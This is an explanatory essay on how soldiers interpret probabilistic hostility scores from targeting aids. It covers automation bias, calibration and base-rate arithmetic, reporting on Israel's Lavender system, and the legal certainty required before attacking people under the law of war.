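# Automation bias and statistical literacy in soldiers' use of probabilistic targeting aids

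## The "59 percent likely hostile" dispute

A targeting aid is software that detects, classifies or ranks possible targets for a person who then decides whether to attack. Some designs also give a numerical score for how likely the people they detect are to be hostile. Soldiers can misuse this score by acting on it without looking further, or by ignoring it because it once misled them. One proposed remedy is to teach soldiers statistics and how the software works. Critics of that remedy think the problem starts earlier, when engineers build software that classifies people as hostile at all.

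Daniel Eichler, a military pilot, and Ronald Thompson, a data engineer who had built software for US Army special operations, made the case for education in *59 Percent Likely Hostile*, a January 2020 article on the defence-policy website War on the Rocks. They begin by imagining a reconnaissance soldier on the march with his platoon who launches a pocket-sized drone to search the trail ahead. Fifteen minutes later, the tablet on his chest vibrates. Three adult men are a kilometre away and approaching, and the application gives them a 59 percent chance of being hostile, based on their location, activity and appearance. It offers three options: investigate further, pass the track to a larger, remotely piloted aircraft that can follow the men, or coordinate a strike.

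Eichler and Thompson observe that different soldiers will read the 59 percent score differently. One takes it as even odds, while another sees that it is well over half and treats the men as certainly hostile. The first reading loses a little information, but the second ignores a large doubt. If the score is accurate over the long run, 41 of every 100 groups that receive it are not hostile. With three men to a group, soldiers who struck every time would hit 123 men from non-hostile groups for every 177 from hostile ones.

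### What Eichler and Thompson propose

The article answered a call for ideas from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body to the US government. The commission asked how the government could ensure that the public, soldiers, commanders and allies trust military AI. This helps explain why Eichler and Thompson want soldiers to use these tools, and why they consider it a failure when a soldier abandons a useful tool, just as when a soldier obeys a wrong one.

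Eichler and Thompson want soldiers to learn about probability, cognitive bias (systematic errors in judgement) and how software reaches its results. Their main example of the first two is the 2016 US presidential election. Hillary Clinton won perhaps 70 in 100 of the forecasters' simulations before the vote. When Donald Trump won, many people concluded that the models had failed, although an outcome with a 30 percent chance is not unusual. Eichler and Thompson blame this reaction on partisan hopes, which led people to focus on the figures that suited them, and on a habit of reading 30 percent as zero. Yet they point out that a cancer patient with a 30 percent chance of survival may well find those odds worth fighting for.

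The comparison correctly shows that a single surprising outcome is weak evidence about whether a score is sound, but other parts of it are less convincing. Eichler and Thompson claim that the many polls with Clinton ahead reduced the models' error but did not make her victory more likely. That is true only to the extent that the polls shared the same mistakes; independent polls with the same lead would have raised her chances. Similarly, in the drone case, location, activity and appearance together are strong evidence if they are independent signs of hostility, but much weaker evidence if all three merely reflect that the men live beside a road that fighters also use.

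In the cancer example, the patient is deciding what to do, and how high the probability must be before acting depends on how much harm a mistake would do. This is the central question for the soldier with the tablet, yet Eichler and Thompson name no percentage at which he may call for a strike. An election forecast can also be checked against the vote count, but after a strike nobody may establish who the dead men were, and then soldiers cannot learn from results how far to trust the score.

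Eichler and Thompson want an infantryman to know roughly how the software arrives at its answer, so that he can spot a factor it leaves out. He need not know how to build a neural network, the kind of program that learns to recognise images from large numbers of examples. For example, a soldier who knows that local fighters dress in a particular style, and that the program does not take this into account, can send the drone back for a closer look. Eichler and Thompson exempt autopilots, fire control and missile guidance because these involve few variables and the operator can trust the machine to carry out a clear instruction.

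In their experience across the US government, current practice falls well short of this. Software comes with a highly technical manual and almost no teaching about how it works. A pilot with a hard question about the aircraft can ask an experienced mechanic, but contractors build and maintain most military software, so a soldier has nobody comparable to ask.

Eichler and Thompson therefore want the Department of Defense to place "application translators" in military and intelligence units. These would be officers or non-commissioned officers who know computer science and statistics. They would fix faults and teach their colleagues about particular applications and the ideas behind them. They would help soldiers notice their own biases, much as performance coaches at hedge funds review investors' decisions after winning and losing streaks. They would also report soldiers' experience to developers,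 including views on how a model should weight its factors and what data it should learn from.

Alongside the translators, soldiers would take basic classes in psychology and in inferential statistics, the methods for drawing conclusions from limited data. They need this teaching early because adrenaline and haste make it impossible in combat. Eichler and Thompson also want everyone who fights to receive it, and they distinguish their plan from a proposal to train an elite corps of naval AI specialists.

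The plan is detailed, but it depends on the assumption that such classes would change what soldiers decide, and Eichler and Thompson cite no experiment in which they did. They also write that the drone has already greatly helped the soldier by detecting people near the platoon and reporting them. This undercuts the importance of the score, because the drone would provide the same help without displaying the 59 percent.

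### French's reply

The military ethicist Shannon French, in *War and Technology*, replies that the proposal misses a critical ethical difference between a system that supplies information, such as where the men are and what they are doing, and one that labels them as hostile or not a threat. Soldiers who receive the information make their own determination, but in her view a label already contains one, even with a percentage attached.

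Here, "label" means the aid's classification of a person, as opposed to a description of what its sensors registered. "Hostile" and "59 percent hostile" are both labels, while "three adults, walking, one carrying a long object" is a description.

Eichler and Thompson expect that operators who do not understand a computer's suggestion will either surrender their judgement to it or dismiss it out of hand. They return more often to the second danger, a loss of confidence in the computer. French's summary of their article presents only the first, saying they worry that automation bias and a poor grasp of statistics may lead the soldier to treat the men as definitely hostile and open fire. Eichler and Thompson never use the term automation bias. The omission matters for any training course, because lessons that only made soldiers more suspicious would reduce the first danger but increase the second.

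### The terms of the argument

Automation bias means giving an automated aid's output more weight than the evidence warrants, or letting it replace one's own search for evidence. French describes it as the assumption "that the machine knows best". In *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo on military AI, Rosen and Anderson-Samways stress that operators verify less for themselves, particularly when events move fast and the system has combined several steps of analysis into a single recommendation. A soldier can follow an aid without bias, but one who sees farm tools on the drone's video and still asks for a strike because of the score shows automation bias, as does one who never opens the video.

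Algorithm aversion is the opposite fault, rejecting an automated aid's advice more often than its accuracy warrants. For example, a platoon might switch off a generally reliable drone after one false alarm. Appropriate reliance lies between the two and means following the aid when it is likely to be right and overruling it when it is likely to be wrong. To do this, a soldier needs some way to tell good alerts from bad ones. Moderate trust isn't enough, because a soldier who accepted half the alerts at random would be no more likely to accept the good ones than the bad ones.

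A score complicates these definitions slightly. Following an aid that only sounds an alarm has a clear meaning, but no single action follows from a figure of 59 percent. The soldier in the scenario could choose any of the three options and claim to have taken the figure into account. Over-reliance then means treating the men as more likely to be hostile than the figure and the other evidence justify.

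The soldier's final decision is a matter of law and ethics. Under the rule of distinction, attackers may direct attacks only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives. French calls this rule the central tenet of *jus in bello*, the part of just war theory that deals with conduct in war. Applying it can depend on small facts. In the Lieber Institute's *Augmented Reality Battlefield* (2022), law professors Robert Lawless and Hitoshi Nasu give the example of a civilian on a mobile phone. The call alone does not make him a target, but if he is passing targeting information about troops to their enemy, he may well be taking a direct part in hostilities.

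Lawless and Nasu also consider a display that shows a soldier only a group of people. They write that such an image may not be enough for an attack unless only enemy combatants are present in the area, and that the soldier would otherwise need further signs such as uniforms or weapons. Three adult men on a trail are such a group. "Hostile" is also not one of the categories in the rule. A man may wish the platoon harm without being a lawful target, so the 59 percent has little legal bearing until someone specifies what the software's designers meant by "hostile".

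### Targeting aids in 2026

The closest known system to the imagined drone is a US Army project. Lafontaine (2025) reports in *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS* that Army researchers and the defence research agency DARPA have worked since 2019 on small drones that search an area by themselves and detect and follow targets. In an exercise at Fort Irwin, California, the drone took off, flew to the area of interest, searched it and sent its detections to soldiers' handheld devices without further human help. A squad leader who tried it liked being able to choose which target to put forward for engagement. As of August 2025, the Army had tested the system but not yet fielded it. Lafontaine describes detections and tracks but no hostility score. FALCONS, a sensor for scouts described in the U.S. Army's *Soldiers Engage with Advanced Battlefield Sensor Prototypes*,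 will include similar recognition software.

Displays worn over the eyes are also at the prototype stage. The Army meant its IVAS headset to help soldiers detect, identify and engage the enemy, but ended testing and production in April 2025, according to *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)*, a report by the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E. Two companies are competing to supply the successor. Terrill's *Startup wants US soldiers to command AI agents through its smart glasses* (2026) reports that Rivet has delivered 70 pairs of smart glasses, which it first conceived as a way to give infantry targeting and navigation information. Anduril has built hundreds of headsets, and Defense Daily's *Anduril Details Upgraded Tech For SBMC Phase 2* reports that the Army may choose between suppliers in 2028.

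Anduril's software is meant to recognise threats such as enemy trucks and artillery, according to РБК-Україна's *Армія США тестує бойові AR-окуляри з підтримкою Gemini і Claude*, a Ukrainian report that relays MIT Technology Review. Recognising a howitzer is much easier than judging a stranger's intentions. Lawless and Nasu thought in 2022 that software might one day do something like the latter, using a person's gait, gestures and handling of objects to estimate, "to varying degrees of certainty", whether that person was taking part in the fighting. A display showing such estimates would closely resemble the 2020 scenario.

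Headquarters already use targeting aids daily. The American one, the Maven Smart System, draws on satellite images, drone video, intercepted signals and other data. A Pentagon official said in September 2026 that more than 100,000 personnel use it (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). According to the Brennan Center, it picks out people as well as objects, and the Pentagon has reportedly used AI to generate and prioritise targets in Iran. *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (Tom's Hardware) describes public demonstrations in which yellow outlines mark potential targets, blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones, and another tool proposes a weapon for each target.

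None of those markings is a hostility score. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a ranked target list with a confidence level beside each entry, but only to illustrate what such a system could do. The best-known real system reported to score individuals is Lavender, which the Israeli military used in Gaza. The 59 percent on a squad's tablet is therefore still hypothetical, as far as the public record shows.

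The yellow outline still matters because it is close to a label without a number, so even a soldier with excellent statistics has no probability to interpret. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) relays journalist Katrina Manson's account of an Army artillery targeter who began as a sceptic, changed his mind about the system, and found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little insight into why it had flagged each target. This is a second-hand account of one man's experience, and it does not show whether the suggestions he accepted were good. It does suggest that the same person can go from distrust to near-automatic acceptance.

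Eichler and Thompson's proposal depends on the factual question of whether training can offset automation bias without causing algorithm aversion in soldiers. French's reply raises another question, which good experimental results alone would not settle. If a soldier understands exactly what 59 percent means and gives it the right weight, is it still wrong for software to classify the three men as hostile before a human has judged them?

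## How a hostility score is made and what it means

Eichler and Thompson list the inputs behind the 59 percent (the men's location, activity and appearance) but do not explain how software would turn them into a number. Programs that score people from sensor data generally go through the same steps, though, and a mistake at any step can change what the number means.

### From the camera to the tablet

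The drone's camera records video, and the drone logs its position and the time. One program picks out the shapes in each frame that are probably people and follows them from frame to frame. If it overlooks a child walking behind the men, or takes a tall boy for an adult, later steps are unlikely to correct the mistake.

Software then describes each group by its features, which are measurable characteristics such as walking speed, distance from a road or a long object in someone's hands. Engineers choose some features. A neural network can also form others from the raw images, and then even the engineers may not know what it responds to. Adding features usually reduces uncertainty, although Eichler and Thompson claim the opposite in War on the Rocks. An informative feature reduces doubt on average, even if it sometimes lowers a particular score from 90 to 60 percent. Extra features do harm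 mainly when engineers have few past cases, because the program then picks up coincidences.

Engineers train the program on past cases that somebody has marked as hostile or not hostile. The program repeatedly computes an output for each case, compares it with the mark, and adjusts its internal weights to reduce the error. When engineers later run it on a new group, it produces a number between 0 and 1 that reflects how closely the group resembles the past cases marked hostile. Nobody should read this number as a probability until someone has checked it against real outcomes.

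Designers also set a threshold, the score at which the aid alerts the soldier. Lowering the threshold produces more false alarms (non-hostile people marked as hostile) and fewer misses (hostile people left unmarked). The last step is the display, where an output of 0.59 could appear as a percentage, a red outline or third place in a ranked list. In a Leiden University bachelor's thesis, *The Influence of AI Systems on Military Decision-Making*, Qalyoen (2026) concludes that such software can influence a decision without making it, because it affects what information people see and how they see it.

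### Where the hostile examples come from

Nobody can check a stranger's intentions the way any artilleryman can check whether a training picture shows a howitzer. What engineers call a training label is a person's judgment about a past case, while the label on the tablet is the program's output.

Some "hostile" marks could come from men who later opened fire. These men were certainly hostile, but they all attacked within view of a sensor, so a program trained on them may miss those who plant bombs at night. Analysts could instead mark old video by judgment, but the program would then learn to reproduce their opinions, including their prejudices. Records of past strikes are worse still if officers wrote down the dead as fighters without finding out who they were. The "not hostile" marks are no easier to assign correctly, because a man who walked past a patrol without shooting may have been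 a farmer or a fighter who had left his rifle at home.

French considers software that engineers might design to detect weapons or hostile intent. Weapons are hard to detect because crude ones vary greatly and improvised bombs have no standard shape. She thinks hostile intent may be even harder, especially when the software has to interpret people from many cultures under stress. She cites psychologist Phil Rubin's testimony to the US Congress about an airport programme for screening passengers by observing them. By her account, Rubin saw no reliable basis for inferring hostility from fleeting facial expressions.

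Engineers cannot measure hostility, so they use proxies, which are measurable features, such as location and dress, that accompanied the hostile marks in past cases. A proxy can work well for a long time for the wrong reason. French describes an experiment in which Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin deliberately trained a bad program to tell wolves from huskies. They used 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further pictures, the program classified any animal as a wolf if the background was snowy or light.

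If most hostile groups in the training data were on roads that fighters use, the program could learn to give a high score to anyone on one. The score could look accurate in tests as long as fighters kept to those roads.

### Calibration

Hostility scores are calibrated if, over many cases, each score matches the share of groups with that score that turn out to be hostile. For example, about 59 percent of the groups scored 59 percent should turn out to be hostile.

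Engineers test calibration on cases whose true status is known and that they kept out of the training data. They sort the cases into bands by score, for example 55 to 63 percent, and compare the average score in each band with the share of cases that were hostile. If only 40 percent of the groups scored 59 were hostile, they can add a correction that turns 59 into 40 before the number reaches the tablet.

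The test needs many verified cases. Among 100 cases scored at 59 percent, the hostile share could easily fall anywhere from 49 to 69 percent by chance, even if the score is perfectly calibrated. Narrowing that range to five points either way takes about 370 cases in that score band alone. An army can also verify some cases more easily than others. It may identify the men it captures but never learn about those who walk away, and the captured men may not be typical.

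Eichler and Thompson write that a group with this score "will be deemed hostile" 59 times out of 100. If the score is tested against analysts' later opinions of whether a group was hostile, a well-calibrated score predicts those opinions, including any errors the analysts share.

A well-calibrated score can still be useless. In a valley where 5 percent of people are hostile, an aid that gave everyone a score of 5 percent would be perfectly calibrated but would not help a soldier tell who is hostile. A score can also be right on average and wrong for particular groups. Qalyoen cites research by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, which found that commercial facial analysis systems misclassified darker-skinned women far more often than lighter-skinned men. The benchmark datasets consisted overwhelmingly of lighter-skinned faces.

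The largest problem for soldiers is that a calibration test only covers conditions like those in which engineers ran it. A program tested on summer video may do badly in winter, when everyone wears a heavy coat and many people carry firewood. People also change their behaviour deliberately, and French expects opponents to adapt as soon as an army fields a new system. If fighters learn that roads raise their scores, they will walk through the fields, and the people left on the roads will mostly be villagers. The tablet would still give those villagers 59 percent, without any sign that the score was no longer accurate.

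Outdated information can do similar damage. Qalyoen relays reports that US forces struck a girls' school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, killing more than 150 people, and that targeting software may have relied on satellite images from when a military facility stood near the site. The Pentagon said it was investigating, so the software's role remains an allegation. The reports also concern a building rather than a hostility score.

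Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for international meetings in Geneva that June, warns that armed forces are adopting AI faster than they test, evaluate and validate it. Properly validating a hostility score would mean repeating the calibration test with newly verified cases whenever the place, the season or the enemy's habits changed.

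### The same evidence in a quieter valley

The effect of a change in the base rate is simple enough to calculate exactly. The base rate is the share of hostile people among all those the aid observes in a given place and time. Suppose engineers trained and calibrated the program on equal numbers of hostile and non-hostile groups, as is common when examples of one kind are scarce. The base rate in their data would then be 50 percent.

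The calculation is easiest in odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not. A probability of 50 percent is odds of 1, and 20 percent is odds of 0.25. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then takes a short form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds that a group is hostile come from the base rate, before anyone looks at that group. The likelihood ratio is how many times more often the evidence occurs among hostile groups than among non-hostile ones. The posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

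A score of 59 percent equals odds of 0.59/0.41, or 1.44. Since the prior odds in the training data were 1, the likelihood ratio is also 1.44. This means that what the drone observed is only 1.44 times as common among hostile groups as among others, which is weak evidence.

Now the platoon takes the drone to a valley where 5 percent of groups are hostile. The prior odds are 0.05/0.95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 1.44 gives odds of 0.076, which is a probability of about 7 percent. Where 20 percent are hostile, the prior odds of 0.25 become 0.36, which is a probability of about 26 percent.

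The source of the difference is easier to see in whole numbers. Suppose the drone observes 1,000 groups in each place, and 72 percent of hostile groups and 50 percent of non-hostile groups show the pattern that earns a score of 59, which gives the same ratio of 1.44.

| Base rate | Hostile groups with the pattern | Non-hostile groups with the pattern | Share of these groups that is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
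| 50% | 360 of 500 | 250 of 500 | 59% |
| 20% | 144 of 200 | 400 of 800 | 26% |
| 5% | 36 of 50 | 475 of 950 | 7% |

In the quietest valley, the drone flags the same proportion of hostile groups as before, but it also flags 475 harmless groups because there are so many more of them. Even a group that the original program scored at 90 percent would have only about a 32 percent chance of being hostile there.

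This correction assumes that only the base rate changed, and that hostile and harmless groups in the new valley each look and behave as they did in the training data. If local farmers carry long tools and the farmers in the training data did not, the likelihood ratio changes as well, and the true figure may be below 7 percent. A program that uses location may also have already lowered its scores in peaceful areas, and a soldier who lowered them again would count the same fact twice and overcorrect.

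Engineers can easily build the correction into the software, but somebody still has to supply the local base rate. No one has a list of the hostile people in a valley, so intelligence officers would have to estimate the rate. If they can say only that it lies between 5 and 20 percent, the software should display a range from 7 to 26 percent.

### One score for three men

The tablet shows a single score for three men, and "59 percent likely hostile" is ambiguous. If the men are either all fighters or all villagers, each has a 59 percent chance of being hostile. But the score might instead be the chance that at least one of them is hostile.

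In that case the chance that none of them is hostile is 41 percent. If each man independently has the same probability p of being hostile, then (1 − p)³ = 0.41. The cube root of 0.41 is about 0.74, so p is about 26 percent. (The match with the 26 percent in the table is a coincidence.) Strikes on 100 such groups would kill about 77 hostile men and 223 others. If every group were instead either all hostile or all harmless, the strikes would kill about 177 hostile men and 123 others.

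When men walk together, the chance that one is hostile is rarely independent of whether the others are, since they tend to be relatives, workmates or comrades. If 59 percent is the chance that at least one of three men is hostile, the average chance for each man could be as low as 20 percent, if hostile groups never contain more than one hostile man, or as high as 59 percent, if everyone in a hostile group is hostile. If 59 percent is instead the chance that all three are hostile, each man's chance would be 84 percent, assuming independence.

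The meaning of a hostility score depends on how people marked the training examples. If an analyst marked a whole group as hostile whenever he saw one rifle, the score predicts whether a group contains at least one armed man. A soldier cannot work this out from the tablet, however well he understands percentages, so the developers would have to tell him.

### How high a score must be

Even for one man and a perfectly calibrated score, the threshold for a strike depends on the harm that each mistake would do. Suppose that killing a non-hostile person counts k times as bad as sparing a hostile one, and that p is the probability that the man is hostile. A strike then does an expected harm of k × (1 − p), and holding fire does an expected harm of p. Striking is less harmful only if p is greater than k × (1 − p), which is the same as saying that

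p must be greater than k/(k + 1).

If killing a non-hostile person and letting a hostile one go are equally bad, k is 1 and the threshold is 50 percent. If killing a non-hostile person is nine times as bad, the threshold is 90 percent, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 99 percent. A score of 59 percent would be enough only for someone who thought that killing a non-hostile person was less than 1.44 times as bad as letting a hostile one go.

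French argues that a system's errors differ ethically in kind as well as in number, and k expresses one such difference. Its value is a moral judgement, so more data cannot reveal it, and it varies between encounters. Sparing a hostile man does little harm if the platoon can take another path, but it may do great harm if he is about to open fire. Two men with the same score can therefore call for different decisions, which is a good reason not to build a fixed threshold into the software. The law also has its own standard of doubt, which may not match the result of this calculation.

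The formula covers only striking and holding fire, but the soldier can also use the tablet to investigate further or pass the track to a larger aircraft, and both would provide more information. If sparing one hostile man counts as one unit of harm and k is 9, then at 59 percent a strike has an expected harm of 3.7 units and holding fire has 0.59. If a closer look always shows whether the man is hostile and adds 0.1 units of harm through delay and risk, the soldier then makes the right choice and the total harm is 0.1 units.

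When such a look is available, striking at once makes sense only if (1 − p) × 9 is less than 0.1, which means p is above about 98.9 percent. Holding fire without looking makes sense only if p is below 10 percent, and between those two values the soldier should look. A man at 95 percent passes the 90 percent threshold, but the soldier still shouldn't strike him while such a look is possible.

A closer look can still be wrong. Suppose the drone's closer video shows a weapon on 80 percent of hostile men and 5 percent of harmless ones. Seeing a weapon then multiplies the odds that a man is hostile by 16, which raises the probability from 59 to 96 percent, while seeing none lowers it to 23 percent. If the soldier strikes only when he sees a weapon, the expected harm is about 0.30 plus any harm caused by taking the look, compared with 0.59 for holding fire without looking. In the valley where 59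 percent really means 7 percent, seeing a weapon would raise the probability only to 55 percent. This is still far below the 90 percent needed to justify a strike, so the soldier should hold fire or keep looking.

### Lavender

Most of what the public knows about Israel's Lavender system comes from *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call. Six Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham that the system rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant in Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Officers used the ratings to choose people to bomb, often in their homes.

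Unlike the training described above, the reported method uses no confirmed examples of harmless people. Human Rights Watch (2024) analysed a February 2023 presentation by an officer in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence division, about a tool that the organisation believes was Lavender or one with the same underlying technology. The tool used positive-unlabelled learning, in which engineers start with a list of known militants and a much larger population whose status nobody has established. The program learns what distinguishes the people on the list from everyone else. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview on the German site netzpolitik.org, computer scientist Rainer Rehak explains that the system then converted each person's resemblance to the known militants into the 1 to 100 rating.

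Such a rating is not a probability unless engineers correct it. Suppose the list of known militants contains a random fifth of all militants. The program learns to predict who is on the list, and someone with a 50 percent chance of being a militant has only a 10 percent chance of being on it. To recover the 50 percent, the engineers must divide by one fifth, but they can only guess that share. If the known militants also differ from the unknown ones, no single correction will work for every rating. This was a serious risk with Lavender. Most of the people it marked were supposed to be junior operatives, and a senior officer told Abraham that the army had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war.

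The proxies had weaknesses too. A 2021 book by the unit's commander, which describes a similar "target machine", lists signs such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant and often changing phones or addresses. Phone changes may have helped identify militants before the war, but one of Abraham's sources pointed out that Palestinians in wartime change phones all the time, and a sign that most people show hardly separates militants from anyone else. Another source said that the training data included civil defence workers as "Hamas operatives", which made the system more likely to pick out civilians who used their phones in similar ways.

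Officers could change the threshold. One told Abraham that they were under constant pressure from superiors to produce more targets, and that they attacked at a lower rating on days without enough. The number of people marked kept changing with the definition of an operative and peaked at 37,000. Rehak says officers lowered the threshold when fighter jets were still available after the initial targets had run out. This is hard to defend in terms of the formula, because a spare aircraft makes a strike easier to carry out but does not make killing a harmless person any less bad.

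According to Abraham, about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected. They judged the system 90 percent accurate at identifying affiliation with Hamas, and the army then approved its sweeping use. The sample included only people the system had already marked, so it could not show how many militants the system missed. The 90 percent figure also reflected the threshold at the time. Lowering the threshold adds people with lower ratings, and if the ratings carry any information, a larger share of those people will be harmless. Affiliation is also a loose standard, because it could include people who worked for Hamas but did not fight.

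Accuracy of 90 percent would still be hard to achieve at such a low base rate. In +972 Magazine's podcast *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, Abraham recalls a source who spoke of 40,000 suspected Hamas militants, which is a base rate of about 1.7 percent in a population of 2.3 million. For nine in ten marked people to be militants, the system would have to be about 500 times as likely to mark a given militant as a given non-militant. If 90 percent accuracy held for all 37,000 people marked, 3,700 would have been marked wrongly, which is less than 0.2 percent of the people in Gaza who were not militants. If the system had instead wrongly marked 1 percent of non-militants while finding as many militants, about 40 percent of the list would have been wrong.

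Officers had little chance to catch such mistakes. In the Spanish edition of Abraham's *Lavender* (2024), one officer says he spent 20 seconds on each target, handled dozens a day and contributed nothing beyond a stamp of approval. He checked only that the target was male, because the armed groups had no women in their military wings. This would catch a woman on the list but not a man who had been given a militant's phone, which the officer said was the most common kind of mistake. The check would double the odds that a remaining target was a militant if half of the wrongly marked people were women, but would barely change them if most were men.

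Later results may not have exposed the errors either. *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale*, a report by the Turkish state broadcaster TRT Haber, relays a claim by +972 that the army recorded as a terrorist everyone it killed after the system had marked them. TRT Haber is openly hostile to Israel, and the claim needs better confirmation. If it is true, those records are useless for testing calibration, and a program trained on them would treat its own mistakes as successes.

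The Israeli army rejects this account. In its reply to the Guardian, it denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people the army could attack. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. In a statement to the Washington Post, which the NZ Herald carried, the army said its tools had made targeting more accurate and reduced harm to civilians.

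The denial of any predictive system is hard to reconcile with the 2023 presentation, in which an army officer described a program for finding new terrorists and said his unit ranked the results and set a threshold. The statement about directives does not directly contradict Abraham's sources, because they described what officers did in practice. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from the British defence research institute RUSI, notes that outsiders cannot fully assess the reports without access to the army's systems. The 90 percent figure therefore rests on anonymous officers' accounts of an internal check.

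## How much certainty the law requires before an attack

A soldier may lawfully attack the three men on the trail only if the soldier believes they belong to the enemy's armed forces or an organised armed group, or are civilians taking a direct part in the fighting at that moment. A villager who planted a bomb last week and is now walking home may no longer be a lawful target, although lawyers disagree about when his participation ends.

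Many states and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also disagree about which members of an armed group soldiers may attack. The states regard every member as a lawful target. Michael Schmitt, a scholar of the law of war, and Michael Schauss, a US Army lawyer, take the same view in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (2019), which sets out the dispute. The ICRC includes only members whose continuing role involves combat. Suppose that 59 of every 100 men who receive the score belong to an armed group, but 15 of those 59 only cook or keep accounts. All 59 are lawful targets on the broad view, but only 44 are on the ICRC's view.

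### The presumption of civilian status

Additional Protocol I is a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war that more than 170 states have joined, though not the United States. Under its Article 50(1), anyone whose status is in doubt "shall be considered to be a civilian". The treaty does not define how much doubt is enough for this rule to apply. During the drafting, Belgium and the United Kingdom proposed that the protection should last until there were reasonable grounds to suppose that the person was about to commit a hostile act, but the delegates rejected that wording.

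Armies could hardly fight if any doubt ruled out an attack, and Schmitt and Schauss argue that states have never applied the rule that way. They also find no opposition to a minimum requirement that an attacker must not act on mere speculation. States take different positions between these limits. The United Kingdom gives a person the benefit of the doubt only if "substantial doubt" remains after the commander has assessed the available information. It adds that the rule does not override the commander's duty to protect his troops, and France made a similar statement when it ratified the treaty. Under Norway's military manual, the doubt is weighed against the consequences of not attacking, as law professors Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts report in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), a series of posts on a West Point website.

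Until July 2023, the US Department of Defense denied that any such presumption existed in customary law, the unwritten but binding rules that arise from state practice. It also warned in its Law of War Manual that enemy fighters would exploit a presumption by hiding among civilians. Critics had long attacked this position. For example, law professor Adil Haque argued in *Misdirected* (2017) that the Manual's guidance on targeting reflected neither the law as it was nor as it should be.

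The revised Manual requires commanders to presume that people are protected unless the available information indicates that they are lawful targets. Commanders may still attack with "some doubt" if they decide in good faith, take feasible steps to verify the target and meet their other duties to reduce harm to civilians. Nasu and Watts object that the presumption goes further than the treaty, because it applies even when a soldier has no doubt, and that it may make troops hesitate. In Articles of War, Schmitt welcomes the change and hopes that training and clear orders will limit any hesitation.

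This disagreement makes little difference to the soldier with the tablet, because he is plainly in doubt. But under the revision, he should start by assuming that the men are civilians and look for evidence that they are not, whereas the alert first presents them as probably hostile.

### Feasible precautions

Article 57 of the same treaty requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful. The 2023 revision of the US Manual added a section on such checks, according to Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*. Feasibility depends on the time and equipment available and on the danger to the attacker's forces. Schmitt considers a precaution infeasible if it would sacrifice the military advantage the attacker expects.

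In Eichler and Thompson's scenario, the men are a kilometre away. Walking at five kilometres an hour, they would need 12 minutes to reach the platoon if it stayed where it was, or about six if the platoon walked towards them. The drone is already in the air, and the soldier can use the tablet to investigate further or to pass the track to a larger aircraft. If he arranges a strike immediately, he skips both checks. Unless they are infeasible for some other reason, the attack would probably breach Article 57 whatever "doubt" means in Article 50. An officer who approves the strike has the same duty to ask for a closer look.

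The checks should concern the men's legal status. The drone's camera could show whether they have uniforms or weapons, and headquarters could say whether friendly troops or local police are in the area. Even a weapon may not establish a man's status. Schmitt and Schauss point out that a man walking armed towards an insurgent camp might carry his rifle for protection in a lawless region, and that a man digging beside a road might not be burying a bomb. Watching either man for longer could help more than getting a sharper picture of him.

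The duty to check targets before an attack is limited to feasible checks, and some checks are feasible only if an army has paid for them in advance. The duty therefore protects civilians less when fewer people are available to make those checks. In early 2025, US Central Command, which oversees operations in the Middle East, wanted to keep its 16 specialists in preventing civilian harm and warned that cuts would increase the risk of "target misidentification", according to ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the wider programme to a handful of people, although the Pentagon may partly revive it.

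### Reasonable certainty

Soldiers follow rules of engagement, which are orders about when they may use force, and rarely work from the treaty text. In Afghanistan and Iraq, US ground forces needed "positive identification" of a target, which their orders defined as "reasonable certainty" that it was a legitimate military target. For counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields, a 2013 US policy required "near certainty" both about the target and that no non-combatants would be hurt. Neither standard specified a percentage, but 59 percent is not reasonable certainty in any ordinary sense of the words.

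Such rules can be stricter than the law, and a government can relax them without changing the law. The Hill reported that in early 2025 Hegseth confirmed he had repealed restrictions on raids and airstrikes abroad, which broadened the range of people US forces could target.

Courts and expert groups have preferred to ask what a reasonable person would do. In its 2003 Galić judgment, the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that a person may be attacked only if it is reasonable to believe, given the attacker's circumstances and information, that the person is a combatant. An expert group's manual on air and missile warfare uses a similar test, in which doubt rules out an attack if it would make a reasonable attacker hold back.

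### Can the standard be a percentage?

Law professor Geoffrey Corn comes closest to proposing a scale of required certainty. According to Schmitt and Schauss, he borrows the standards that US courts apply to police searches. An attacker would need only reasonable suspicion to target military personnel and equipment, and probable cause to target objects that civilians normally use. Targeting civilians who are taking part in the fighting would require a preponderance of evidence, and targeting unconventional targets away from active hostilities would require something like clear and convincing proof.

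Lawyers usually understand a preponderance as anything over 50 percent. An accurate score of 59 percent would therefore meet that standard, provided that "hostile" meant taking a direct part in the fighting. Corn does not turn his standards into percentages, and doing so is risky because a soldier could meet the threshold and still be wrong 41 times in 100.

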